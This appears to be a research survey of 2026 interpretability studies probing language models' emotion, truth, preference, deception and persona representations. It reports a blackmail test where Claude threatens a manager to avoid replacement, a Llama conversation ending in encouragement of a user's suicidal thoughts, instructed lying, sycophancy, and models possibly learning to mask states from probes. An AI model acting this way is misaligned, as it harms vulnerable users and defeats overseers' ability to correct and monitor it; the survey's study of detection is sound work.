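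The researchers next ran the probe over a large collection of natural documents. The activations were very weak overall, and the passages that activated the probe most had little discernible emotional content. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the generated dialogues, and they hesitate to treat it as evidence of a lasting state. Their caution seems right. The lack of emotional content is ambiguous, since a probe for unexpressed emotion should respond to some passages that don't look emotional, but the weak activations are better evidence that the probe failed to generalise.

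### Storage in keys and values

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that if a lasting state exists, the model probably represents it nonlinearly, where a linear probe would miss it, or holds it implicitly in its keys and values. These are vectors that attention uses to retrieve information from earlier tokens. At each layer, an attention head computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ for every token. To process token $t$, the head compares that token's query with the key of every token so far, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to combine the values:

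$$a_{ti}=\frac{e^{q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{m}}}{\sum_{j\le t}e^{q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{m}}},\qquad o_t=\sum_{i\le t}a_{ti}\,v_i$$

Here $m$ is the length of a key, and $o_t$ is what the head retrieves for token $t$. The keys determine how much the head retrieves from each earlier token, and the values determine what it retrieves. Models usually store the keys and values so they can reuse them for each new token, as *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026) describes.

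Suppose a text describes a nurse as exhausted, and she then tells a colleague how to find the pharmacy. Her exhaustion could remain in the attention keys and values of the description without affecting the activations on the tokens of her explanation. A trait score averaged over those tokens would then miss it. If the colleague next asks how she is, the new query may match those keys strongly, bringing the exhaustion into the activations when it becomes relevant.

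In one experiment consistent with this account, researchers wrote 16 passages about two people with different emotions, followed by a sentence that mentioned both again. When the text returned to one person, the vector for that person's emotion was weak in early layers and stronger in later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed weak. The model seems to retrieve a person's emotion when that emotion becomes relevant.

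However, the model computes keys and values from the activations at the same token, so they can't contain information that those activations lack. In principle, a researcher could find a stored state by probing the activations at the description's tokens. For the grieving user, the researcher would probe the tokens of the caring script. It would be harder to show that the reply draws on something more than the script's words.

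Researchers disagree about what the vectors are because the signal does not persist. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, point out that fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for an episode. They argue that Claude's vectors are better described as representations of emotional concepts, which affect the output like any other feature of the context. Sofroniew and colleagues agree that the vectors represent concepts, but they doubt that persistence is the right test for a transformer, which can look up earlier information when needed.

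Goldenberg and Gross also state that the model's attention doesn't narrow. This goes beyond the evidence, because attention weights depend on the activations, and nobody appears to have measured whether the emotion vectors change those weights. But their description of the vectors as concepts fits the expectation that sincere and performed replies will score the same, because a model can use the concept of love to write a loving reply whether or not anything like love led to it.

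### Deflected emotions

While searching for a lasting state, Sofroniew and colleagues did find a set of directions that respond to restraint. They took 15 emotions and had a model write dialogues in which a character hid one emotion behind another, with 100 dialogues for each of the 210 possible pairs. In one, Cameron has lost a promotion to a less experienced colleague and is privately desperate, but stays calm while discussing it at work. For each hidden emotion, the researchers averaged the activations over the character's turns, subtracted the average for all the emotions, and removed neutral variation as before.

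The design leaves open what the resulting vectors measure. Suppose each activation is the sum of a contribution $h_e$ from the hidden emotion $e$ and a contribution $d_j$ from the displayed emotion $j$. Because a character never displays the emotion that they are hiding, the vector for $e$ works out as

$$(h_e-\bar h)-\tfrac{1}{14}(d_e-\bar d)$$

where the bars denote averages over all 15 emotions. Averaging cancels most of the effect of the displayed emotions. But the dialogues include no one who is angry and shows it, so $h_e$ could stand for anger itself, for the act of holding anger back, or for a situation in which most people would be angry.

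In natural text, the vector for hidden anger was most active where someone denied being angry, or said things were okay when they had reason to be upset. The researchers therefore call vectors of this kind "emotion deflection" vectors. Those for positive emotions were harder to interpret, perhaps because people have less reason to hide happiness.

Deflection vectors had little in common with the story vectors for the same emotions. The anger deflection vector was closer to the story vectors for "docile" and "hurt", which people may show in place of anger. When the researchers removed nearly everything the story vectors could account for, about 80% of each deflection vector's length remained.

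The anger deflection vector also separated replies that had similar scores on the ordinary anger vector. When users insulted Claude or threatened to have it shut down, it answered calmly, and the deflection vector was active while the ordinary vector was not. Neither was active for calm or factual messages. When users described injustices against other people, Claude disapproved openly, and the deflection vector stayed inactive. The deflection vector clearly added information here, but anyone could have told the groups apart by reading the users' messages. The researchers also couldn't explain why deflection vectors were active for some strongly positive messages, such as praise for Claude.

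In one scene used to test steering, David's grandmother had died and a friend offered to help. Without steering, the model had David say that he felt lost without her. When the researchers added the deflection vector for sadness, he said that he was fine and needed to be alone. When they instead subtracted the ordinary sadness vector, he said that he was glad and excited. Adding the deflection vector led David to deny his sadness, while subtracting the ordinary vector changed his mood. The published examples cover only four emotions, with one scene each.

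The researchers also used a scenario in which Claude could blackmail a manager to avoid being replaced. An early version of the model did so in 22% of runs, and in 72% when they added the ordinary "desperate" vector. The anger deflection vector became active as Claude drafted a politely worded threat, but steering with deflection vectors had little or no effect on the rate of blackmail. The researchers argue that if the anger deflection vector represented inner anger, adding enough of it should have made blackmail more common. This argument is somewhat weak, because the ordinary anger vector increased blackmail only up to a moderate strength and reduced it at higher strengths.

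The deflection vectors seem to mark when the context implies an emotion that the speaker doesn't express. This also happens when someone stays calm under insult because she isn't bothered, so an active anger deflection vector doesn't show that a calm reply hides anger.

Training could make it more important to distinguish a hidden emotion from an absent one. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that teaching a model to suppress emotional expression may leave the underlying representations in place and teach it to mask them. The deflection vectors might not detect this masking, because they came from written scenes about people who conceal their feelings, and a model that had learned to conceal its own states might represent that concealment differently.

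In the example of the grieving user, a deflection vector could help only if the script gave the speaker an emotion to hold back. If the hidden instruction said the assistant was tired of these conversations but had to sound warm, the vector for deflected tiredness might be active in the scripted reply but not in the uninstructed one. The original caring script implies no contrary emotion for the vector to detect.

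## Playing a role and taking on its beliefs

A truth probe could check a scripted claim such as "I lost my father too" only if it still worked during role-play. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) examines whether a model playing a historical figure comes to represent what it says in that role as true. For example, a model speaking as Charles Darwin in 1882 readily asserts things that scientists have since rejected.

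### Claims that Darwin would have accepted

The study used 15 personas. Ten were historical people, such as Marie Curie and Machiavelli, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 statements of each of several kinds. These are examples for Darwin:

| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | An invisible "aether" transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
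| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

Sturgeon and colleagues call the false claims that the persona would accept "era-believed" and those it would reject "era-false". Their main comparison is between these two groups. The claims in both are false and cover similar topics, so whether a claim is true today can't explain a difference between the groups.

The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B each role in four ways:

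- a system prompt that described the person, the period and the limits of their knowledge;
- up to 32 questions and answers with biographical facts that never named the person;
- fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers written by Claude Sonnet 4;
- character training, a longer procedure that trains the model on a written account of the person's outlook and then on self-descriptions in character.

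The system prompt and the fine-tuning both got the model to play its role well. When asked for its name, birthplace and similar details, it answered in character 100% of the time with the system prompt, 98.4% with the fine-tuning, and only 50.4% with the biographical facts.

For comparison, the researchers also trained models on bad medical advice, which made them malicious in unrelated conversations. This effect, called emergent misalignment, also appears in the insecure-code result that Marks and colleagues discuss. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* links it to features for misaligned personas, so the comparison models may also be playing a role, though no prompt assigned it.

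To measure represented truth, the researchers trained a probe on 800 true and 800 false statements and read each test statement at its last token. They then rescaled the probe's output $s$ so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1:

$$z=\frac{s-\mu_{\text{false}}}{\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}}}$$

The lift is the change in $z$ after training. A lift of +1 would raise the $z$ of a typical false statement to that of a typical true one.

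The researchers ran two behavioural tests alongside the probe. In both, they inserted a false claim into the model's turn as if the model had just made it. In the challenge test, the user then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," and another model judged whether the model stood by the claim. In the reasoning test, the user asked a question whose answer depended on the claim, and the judge model assessed whether the model reasoned from it.

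### Similar behaviour, different changes inside

The figures for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Training | Lift in truth score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on in-character answers | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Character training and emergent misalignment produce similar behaviour, but the misaligned model's truth scores moved more than twice as far. The figures don't all cover the same statements, however. The +0.28 lift is the average for two categories, denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible. The 56% and 82% come from 390 claims, 30 from each of 13 categories, including errors such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany". The average lift across all 13 categories was only about +0.11.

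The +0.124 for character training measures how much more the era-believed claims rose than the era-false ones at layer 30. At layer 56, where the researchers measured the misaligned model, the gap was +0.201. Layer 56 is probably the better guide, because a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on chat-formatted statements at layers 24 to 30. For the misaligned model, the closest equivalent is how much more atrocity claims rose than ordinary factual errors, which was +0.27. The difference between the two kinds of training is therefore fairly small, and the two figures come from very different claims.

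The contrast between ordinary fine-tuning and character training is better supported, because the behavioural tests used the same inserted claims for both, all of which people of the era believed. A reader who saw only those claims could not have told the models apart, but only one kind of model usually backed down when challenged.

The fine-tuned models stood by 64.9% of the claims that are true today and that their personas accepted, but only 14.2% of the false claims believed in their personas' eras. Modesty alone would not explain this difference, because it would have affected both kinds of claim. Some of the backing down could still be part of the performance. The fine-tuned Darwin's system prompt described him as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, and when challenged about the aether, he replied that he was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty.

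The misaligned model showed the opposite mismatch. It stood by false claims at high rates in every category, including ordinary geography, where its truth scores had risen by only 0.01. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that, for this model, the behavioural tests measure how rigidly it holds to its own claims in general. But it defended only 35% of true statements, so a simple refusal to back down doesn't explain the results. A challenge test can therefore suggest a belief that the truth probe doesn't detect.

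These results support the idea that similar behaviour can go with different internal changes. The researchers took a second linear score, for whether a claim is true rather than which character is speaking, and checked it against the model's answers to follow-up questions. This helped tell these changes apart, and they didn't need a nonlinear probe.

### A partial pull towards the role's beliefs

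Sturgeon and colleagues summarise their findings as "role-play is shallow". Yet even a system prompt changed the truth scores in a way that favoured the persona's beliefs. They measured this with a "protection gap", the change in the average score of era-believed claims minus the change for era-false claims:

$$\text{gap}=\Delta_{\text{era-believed}}-\Delta_{\text{era-false}}$$

At layer 56, the gap was +0.86 for the system prompt, +0.93 for fine-tuning, +0.46 for 32 biographical facts and +0.56 for character training. It was positive for all 15 personas under both the system prompt and fine-tuning. These figures are in the probe's raw units and can't be compared with the lifts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap after fine-tuning was only +0.08 at layer 30.

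At layer 30, the system prompt lowered the probe's scores for all types of claim, but least for claims the persona would have accepted, so a positive gap doesn't mean that the persona's beliefs came to look true. Scores fell by 0.91 for era-believed claims and by 1.88 for era-false claims, and scores for true statements also fell. After fine-tuning, era-believed claims scored 0.43 on the calibrated scale, compared with 0.86 for claims that are true today and that the persona accepted.

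Part of the gap in Llama also did not depend on the particular person. At layer 30, the gap was +0.88 with the matched biographical facts, +0.67 with facts about the other personas, and +0.33 with neutral facts about subjects such as Antarctica. About three quarters of the effect appeared even with the wrong biographies, perhaps because any historical material makes old theories fit the context better. In Qwen 3 8B, a smaller model, only the matched facts produced a positive gap, although the estimates were much noisier.

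When someone uses a truth probe to detect performed behaviour, a slightly raised score for a false claim could mean that the model has begun to accept the role's view, or just that the claim suits the conversation.

### What the truth probe may be tracking

Superseded theories often sound plausible, and the probe may respond to plausibility rather than truth. The era-believed claims scored 0.43 after rising by only 0.05, so they were already at about 0.38 before the model took on any role. Although these claims were false, they scored well above the typical false statement in the probe's training data.

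But plausibility doesn't easily explain the protection gap, because the era-false claims started at almost the same level as the era-believed ones. Before the model was given any role, the raw averages at layer 30 were −0.97 for era-false claims and −1.10 for era-believed claims. A separate linear probe separated the two groups with 95.2% accuracy, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). This is another measured case of two groups with nearly the same value on one score and different values on a second. But the second probe could be responding to the content of the claims, such as whether they resemble a textbook theory or an invented event, rather than to what a persona would endorse.

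That difference in content also limits the main comparison. Matching the topics doesn't make a claim about the aether equivalent to one about the Sun orbiting the Earth, and a historical role could affect the two claims differently for reasons unrelated to belief. The comparison with emergent misalignment is weaker still, because it compares theories about nature with denials of genocide. Sturgeon and colleagues did show that the amount of training didn't explain the gap. With the same number of examples, a model trained to speak as Ada Lovelace stood by claims believed in her era 3.3% of the time, while a misaligned model stood by its own claims 45.8% of the time.

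Among the fine-tuned personas, the probe scores correlated weakly with whether the model defended a claim (r = 0.21). It defended about 7% of claims whose score was one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. This correlation could again reflect the claims' plausibility. It fell to 0.15 when the researchers used the change in each claim's score rather than the score, which removes much of any fixed difference in plausibility between claims. The misaligned model showed no such correlation within categories.

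How a statement is presented to a model may also matter. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares bare statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?", and reports that adding the question changes the geometry of truth probes. Sturgeon and colleagues mainly scored bare statements in the user's turn, so the model was reading the claims rather than asserting or judging them. However, placing the statements in the model's own turn gave similar results.

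Training can also rotate the truth direction, so that a probe from the original model no longer points along it. At layer 56, the cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.82 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.40 after character training, and was 0.58 for the misaligned model. The researchers therefore trained a new probe for each trained model, but a difference in scores may then come from the new probe or its calibration rather than from the activations.

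Emergent misalignment passes a check on this. With the original probe and calibration, the lift on atrocity denial rose from +0.29 to +0.48. The result for character training depends much more on the method:

| Probe direction | Calibration | Gap after character training, layer 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Original model | +0.04 |
| Trained model | Trained model | +0.201 |
| Original model | Trained model | +0.39 |

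The gap is positive each time, so character training probably does move the model's representations towards the persona's beliefs. Its size is very uncertain.

### Truth scores that reverse

Other work suggests that a conversation can reverse a truth score. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions with each possible answer filled in, and trained a linear probe to recognise the factual answer. When a user said it was "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers, the probe's scores reversed too. The probe had apparently learned which answer the model was supposed to give.

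The researchers then added opposite-day examples to the training data to find a direction that stayed correct under that instruction. Even this direction reversed on some questions in longer role-play. They replayed one conversation in which a model talks about being conscious, and another in which it describes the power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. Basic science facts kept roughly the same scores throughout. But on questions related to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), the probe ended up scoring the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones.

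Gemma's scores changed in much the same way whether it had taken part in the conversation or was processing a transcript from another model. A science-fiction story had a much weaker effect when the context clearly presented it as a story.

This seems to conflict with the small shifts in the historical personas. The material may explain the difference. Many of the historical claims concern settled facts about the world, whereas the consciousness conversation is about the speaker, and several turns of dialogue had already argued for the answer. Lampinen and colleagues also scored answers to questions, which may make a probe more likely to track what the current character would say. No experiment has yet compared these explanations directly. Until then, a truth probe is safest to use during role-play on facts the character has no stake in, which excludes claims such as "I lost my father too".

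### A preference score that follows the role

A score can also track the role because of how the model works rather than because of a fault in the probe. The preference direction mentioned earlier comes from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, by Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026). They repeatedly asked Gemma 3 27B to choose between two tasks and used its choices to calculate how much it favoured each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict this from the activations at the end of the user's message. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured preferences at r = 0.867.

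The researchers trained the probe only on the default Assistant, then applied it to six other personas, including a sadist called Damien Kross. His preferences were slightly opposed to the Assistant's (r = −0.146), so a probe that tracked only what the Assistant would like should have predicted his choices worse than chance. Instead, the probe's predictions correlated positively with his choices (r = +0.243), though weakly, accounting for about 6% of the variation.

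Another test used 500 harmful tasks, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. The researchers filled in a response that carried out each task and compared the scores:

| | Harmful minus harmless, preference probe | Harmful minus harmless, text-only comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Default Assistant | −4.52 | −3.23 |
| Evil persona | +1.15 | −1.01 |

The text-only comparison used embeddings of the conversations, much like Jisun's control for empathy scores. Its score moved in the same direction but didn't change sign, so the conversations' content doesn't fully explain the reversal in Gemma.

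The direction also influenced behaviour. The researchers could move the rate at which the model chose a given task from about 5% to 95%, averaged over the six personas, by adding the direction to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's. They could also make the evil persona choose helpful tasks, although its prompt called for harmful ones. This is evidence against the suggestion that the direction only strengthens obedience to the persona prompt.

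A high preference score thus seems to mean that the current character favours something, whichever character that is. If a hidden instruction gave the model the role of a devoted bereavement counsellor, comforting a grieving user would probably score highly, as it probably would for the default Assistant. A researcher could therefore learn little from the score about whether the character had been assigned. To tell the two replies apart, the researcher would do better with a second score that stays the same when the role changes, as the truth scores for historical claims mostly did.

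Gilg and colleagues also looked for signs of a single set of preferences beneath all the personas, as the masked-shoggoth picture might predict. When a probe trained on one persona made errors about another, the errors leaned towards the first persona and not especially towards the Assistant. This is only modest evidence against a hidden agent, because all the probes were trained on choices made in character.

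Roles may not share a preference direction in every model, or for every way of creating a role. In Qwen 3.5 122B, the harmful and harmless tasks moved closer together under the evil persona but kept their order, and steering had almost no effect. When the researchers fine-tuned that model into a sadist instead of prompting it, the probes hardly transferred (r = −0.10 from the Assistant to the sadist and +0.05 in the other direction). A role trained into the weights may use different directions from a role in the prompt. Removing the preference direction from Gemma changed only 1% to 2% of its choices, so it isn't the only direction that affects them.

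### The Assistant, its roles and characters in stories

If preferences and sometimes truth scores follow the role, a more direct approach is to look for something that marks role-playing itself. Danilov and colleagues tried this in an August 2026 preprint, comparing three settings in Gemma 3 4B: the default Assistant, four assigned personas, and characters in stories that the model wrote. The first two settings used emotional messages from users, and the story characters expressed the same range of emotions.

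They recorded features at points where information about the speaker seemed likely to be concentrated, such as the boundary between turns and the word "I" in the reply. They discarded features that were rare, that appeared equally in every setting, or that disappeared when they reworded the prompt. They then steered with each remaining feature and had a language model describe what changed.

The Assistant-like features mentioned earlier were active, on average, in 83% of Assistant samples, 51% of role-play samples and 2% of story samples. The overlap between the Assistant and the personas shrank in later layers, where features for tone and subject matter distinguished one persona from another. On this evidence, a model playing a pirate is closer to an Assistant with altered traits than to a pirate in a novel.

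One feature comes close to being a marker of performance. It was active in about 4% of Assistant samples, but in at least 97.5% of samples from stories and from three of the four personas. When the model was playing an elaborate elven archivist, steering against the feature made the reply read more like the Assistant introducing itself under her name. Llama 3.1 8B had a similar feature that was almost never active in the Assistant's replies and almost always active in stories and personas.

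The feature may, however, respond to vivid, literary writing more than to role-playing. It was active in only 45% of samples from the fourth persona, a teacher called Jane, who was just as much an assigned role but whose style was the closest to the Assistant's. The samples were not matched for wording, so they cannot separate the two explanations, and the descriptions of what each feature does depend on a language model's judgement. The work also covers only two small models and four personas.

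With a caring script, the feature might never activate, because the scripted reply still comes from the Assistant in its usual style. A distressed user could also activate it without a script. In Gemma, it was active in 23% of the default Assistant's samples when the user expressed stress.

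## What changes across layers and tokens

The scores discussed so far reduce a reply to a single reading or average, so two replies could get the same score even if their activations changed in different ways. Several studies from 2026 therefore track the activations over a series of readings, called a trajectory.

A series of readings can run across layers or across tokens. Readings of one token at successive layers follow the model's processing of that token, and the difference between neighbouring readings is what the layer between them added to the residual stream. Readings at one layer over successive tokens or conversation turns follow the text. A path across tokens connects separate readings, because the model doesn't produce one token's activation by adjusting the previous token's.

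The same measures describe both kinds of path. Let $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_n$ be the activations in order. Then

$$v_t=h_t-h_{t-1},\qquad L=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\lVert v_t\rVert,\qquad \cos\theta_t=\frac{v_t\cdot v_{t-1}}{\lVert v_t\rVert\,\lVert v_{t-1}\rVert}$$

The length of $v_t$ is the step change, $L$ is the path length, and $\theta_t$ is the turning angle. The path continues straight at 0° and reverses direction at 180°. In a series of trait scores, the step change is the difference between neighbouring scores, and the path length is the total amount of change.

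Suppose that three replies of four tokens each have these empathy scores:

| Token scores | Average | Total change |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1, 1, 1, 5 | 2 | 4 |

Averaging the scores hides the difference between the steady reply and the other two. Total change reveals it, but can't distinguish a reply that starts warmly from one that ends warmly. Nor does a steady score show that a reply is sincere. A model following a caring script could score evenly throughout, while a sincere reply could open with strong sympathy and then turn to practical help.

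Much of the change in a real series of scores probably comes from the words themselves, since "sorry" and "Tuesday" would score differently in any reply. If two replies have the same wording, a researcher can compare them token by token, and any difference in score at a given token must come from the context. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) shows one such pair, in which only the persona in the system prompt differs, deceptive in one case and honest in the other.

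The same study uses a probe that learns a weight for each token instead of weighting them all equally. With weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first two replies in the table would score 2 and 3.8. A weighted average can therefore separate some replies without measuring how the score changes from token to token.

### Honest answers, lies and failed lies

*Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of paths across layers, and it concerns lying. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B whether statements such as "A group of lions is called a pride" were true or false, using either an ordinary system prompt or one of 156 instructions to lie. At each layer, they computed a difference-of-means direction for factuality, separately for honest answers and for lies.

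The two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers. They began to diverge at about layer 9 and were almost opposite by the late layers. Yang and colleagues call this change "rotation" and measure it as the largest drop in the cosine between the two directions from a layer in the first half of the network to one in the second half. The largest possible drop is 2, and the average for lying was 1.45.

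Rotation isn't a sign of dishonesty, since it averaged 1.40 in a task where the model read where an object was from Alice's side of a table and had to describe its position from Bob's. It averaged 1.16 when the model followed an instruction to agree with the user, but drops that large were common when the researchers shuffled the true and false labels (p = 0.63), so the evidence for rotation in sycophancy is weak.

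There may also be less movement than the word "rotation" suggests. As with the two kinds of agreement, the directions could separate just because a second signal grows. Let the first coordinate be the truth of the statement, with size 1, and the second the answer the model is about to give, with size $g$. The factuality direction is then proportional to $(1, g)$ for honest answers and $(1, -g)$ for lies, and the cosine between them is

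$$\frac{1-g^2}{1+g^2}$$

This value is 1 before the model represents the answer and falls to −0.8 when $g$ is 3, although the model's representation of the truth never changes.

The causal evidence fits this explanation. Yang and colleagues copied the average outputs of a few attention heads from lying runs into honest ones. As they copied more heads, the model's answer and the factuality direction both shifted towards those in the lying runs. They conclude that the lying and the rotation have a common cause, but don't claim that the rotation causes the lying.

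The researchers then followed individual answers through the layers, comparing honest answers, successful lies, and failed lies, in which the model answered correctly despite an instruction to lie. At each layer they projected the activation onto three directions: true versus false, honest versus lying, and successful versus failed lies. With 32 layers, this gave 96 numbers per answer. The three kinds of answer began close together and diverged at around layer 9. A linear classifier identified the right group 90% of the time on new statements, compared with 33% for guessing.

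An honest answer and a failed lie about the same statement are a surface match, at least in the "True" or "False" that each one gives:

| Group | Instruction | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | ordinary | correct |
| Successful lie | lie | wrong |
| Failed lie | lie | correct |

Yang and colleagues don't report how well the classifier separated honest answers from failed lies, but its overall accuracy of 90% sets a minimum. The 33% chance level implies three groups of equal size, so these two make up two thirds of the data. Even if every error fell on them, the classifier would still have labelled 85% of them correctly.

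It could have done so just by detecting the instruction. Failed lies were close to successful lies on the honest-versus-lying direction and close to honest answers on the success-versus-failure direction. The first direction therefore seems to track the instruction and the second to track the answer, and together they can identify all three groups.

The researchers also tested the classifier on instructions it hadn't seen in training, to check that it wasn't relying on the wording of the prompts. Accuracy fell to 77%, which by the same calculation guarantees only about 66% on the matched pair. But every new instruction asked for lies, and the honest answers all followed the same fixed prompt, so a classifier could separate the pair perfectly just by recognising that prompt.

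Failed lies are harder to explain this way, because on the true-versus-false direction they followed neither of the other groups. Their rotation was also weaker, at 1.03, though this figure comes from only six prompts. Perhaps the model had begun to prepare the false answer and didn't finish. If so, the path would contain information about how the model reached its answer that isn't in the instruction or the answer itself.

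A further experiment removed the explicit instruction to lie. In one scenario, the model played a Volkswagen salesman whose customer asked whether the company's rigged emissions test had been an accident. The model sometimes lied and sometimes told the truth despite the incentive to lie. A classifier trained on these role-plays distinguished the lies, the truthful answers and ordinary honest answers with 82% accuracy. The classifier trained on explicit lies reached 68% on the role-plays, so it was not just detecting the word "lie". This experiment also gives no separate figure for distinguishing truthful answers in the role from ordinary honest answers, which would be the closest comparison to the two replies to the grieving user.

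### Sycophancy, token by token

Measuring activations at each token can show when a behaviour begins inside the model. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how activations moved as a model read sycophantic replies. For each of 23 models, they selected the internal units most associated with sycophancy, usually about 60 out of many thousands. They reduced these to a few principal components and mapped which regions contained mostly sycophantic or mostly non-sycophantic examples. They then fed fixed replies through the model and plotted a point for each token.

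The path sometimes entered the sycophantic region before the wording became recognisably sycophantic. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may start organising an agreeable answer before it writes an agreeable phrase. They also plotted a single average over the sycophantic passage, which can't show this early entry.

Another possibility is that the region covers ordinary polite openings. To rule this out, we would need to know how often the paths of truthful replies also enter it. The published plots show only four sycophantic replies in activation space, and they show them in two dimensions, although even three components explain only 73% of the variation in the selected units on average. The four paths curved in different ways, and the researchers conclude that no universal route into sycophancy exists.

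Repetition gave a clearer pattern. When a model got stuck repeating a phrase, its path usually moved into the region for repetition and stayed there. In several examples, it started moving there during the phrase's first occurrence, before any repetition. Sycophantic replies, and probably caring ones, have no comparable loop, so there is less reason to expect their paths to settle.

Wang and colleagues also compared versions of a model at different stages of training, using the same prompts and pairs of truthful and sycophantic answers. Because the text is fixed, any difference between the paths must come from the weights. This design would be good for comparing a model trained on caring scripts with one that wasn't.

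However, training can move the map itself. Training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of sycophantic answers rotated the relevant subspace by about 25° on average, compared with 10° for training on preferences between answers. A path plotted on the original model's map could therefore appear to change only because that map no longer fits the trained model.

### Drift over a conversation

The longest series of scores come from conversations. *The Assistant Axis* scored each of the model's turns on the axis that separates the default Assistant from other characters. Language models played the users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The scores stayed near the Assistant end in conversations about coding or writing. They fell much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, in all three models tested.

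In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B talked with a simulated user in distress. The model was cautious at first and described its purpose as providing assistance. As the reading slowly fell, the model began to claim a special relationship with the user, and it eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. The readings were already falling before the most harmful reply. An average over the whole conversation would not have shown this decline, because it would have combined the high early readings with the low later ones.

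The replies also changed before that point. A reader could have become worried when the model first claimed a special bond, and the study didn't test whether the activations would have given an earlier warning than the text.

The user's latest message may affect the model's position more than the model's own previous state does, although the term "drift" suggests the opposite. A numerical summary of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reading, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reading had moved since the previous turn. The researchers infer that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message, but they didn't report how much the previous reading would add to the prediction, which would be a more direct test.

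Messages with emotional disclosures were among those that led to low readings. The grieving user's message could therefore lower the reading whether the reply was scripted or uninstructed, so a low reading would be poor evidence of a script.

The study's larger test of whether these readings predict harm used a single reading. The researchers had Qwen 3 32B and the other models answer an unrelated question in one of the study's roles, then asked a harmful question on the next turn. Readings further from the Assistant end correlated with more harmful answers (r = 0.39 to 0.52, or about 15% to 27% of the variation). An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers, so distance alone was not enough to predict harm.

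An intervention also worked on the level of the reading and not on its history. If $v$ is the axis scaled to length 1 and $\tau$ is a chosen minimum, the researchers replaced each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - v\,\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\,0)$$

This leaves readings above $\tau$ unchanged and raises lower ones to $\tau$. Applied to several layers at once, it reduced harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. When the researchers replayed the distressed user's messages with this limit in place, Llama recognised the signs of distress and suggested contact with other people. Position on the axis therefore affects behaviour, but none of these results shows that how the model reached that position also does.

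### Little momentum from word to word

If activations kept moving in the same direction, their recent path would help predict where they went next. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested this in GPT-2, a small 2019 model, using ordinary stories. Barenholtz fitted a straight line to the activations of three consecutive words, then compared its direction with the next few steps in the activations. He used the absolute cosine, which ignores whether a step goes forwards or backwards along the line.

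| Layer | Next step | One word later | Two words later | Three words later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Final layer | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Two random directions would give about 0.03. At layer 6, which Barenholtz mainly used to predict how fast people read, the direction almost disappeared after one word. He concludes that the model effectively computes each word afresh from the full context. Two Pythia models showed the same rapid decline.

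Even the value of 0.44 may not reflect any persistence. Consecutive steps share a point, because one begins where the other ends. If the activations were unrelated points in a high-dimensional space, each with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected cosine between consecutive steps would be

$$\frac{-\sigma^2}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2}\,\sqrt{2\sigma^2}}=-\frac{1}{2}$$

A line fitted to three points runs in the direction from the first to the third, so the same calculation gives an absolute cosine of 0.5 for unrelated points. The measured value of 0.44 is slightly lower.

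The final layer doesn't show this rapid decline. Its cosine is equally high at one, two and three words' distance, whereas momentum would normally fade. The constant value could mean that the activations mostly move back and forth along a shared axis, which the absolute cosine can't distinguish from steady movement in one direction. GPT-2 is also far smaller than current chat models, which may behave differently.

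The model can still use earlier text, because attention can retrieve a speaker's emotion when it becomes relevant, so a lasting influence need not appear as steady movement from one token to the next. A path can also be useful without momentum. In Barenholtz's data, for example, people read a word slightly more slowly when its activation landed far from the fitted line, even after he accounted for how predictable the word was.

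### Turning angles in agents

Turning angles measured across whole conversation turns have had some practical success, but how much they help depends on the task. In *Geometry of Divergence*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied models that solved mathematics and coding problems or handled simulated customers' requests to an airline or a shop. They took one activation at the end of each user message and computed the cosine between consecutive steps, which they call temporal curvature. A lower cosine means a sharper change of direction.

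Failed attempts had lower average cosines than successful ones in every setting, but the gap varied:

| Task | Model | Gap in average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | one model | 0.148 |
| Mathematics | one model | 0.047 |
| Airline | Qwen3-14B | 0.049 |
| Airline | Qwen3-32B | 0.088 |
| Shop | Qwen3-14B | 0.030 |
| Shop | Qwen3-32B | 0.035 |

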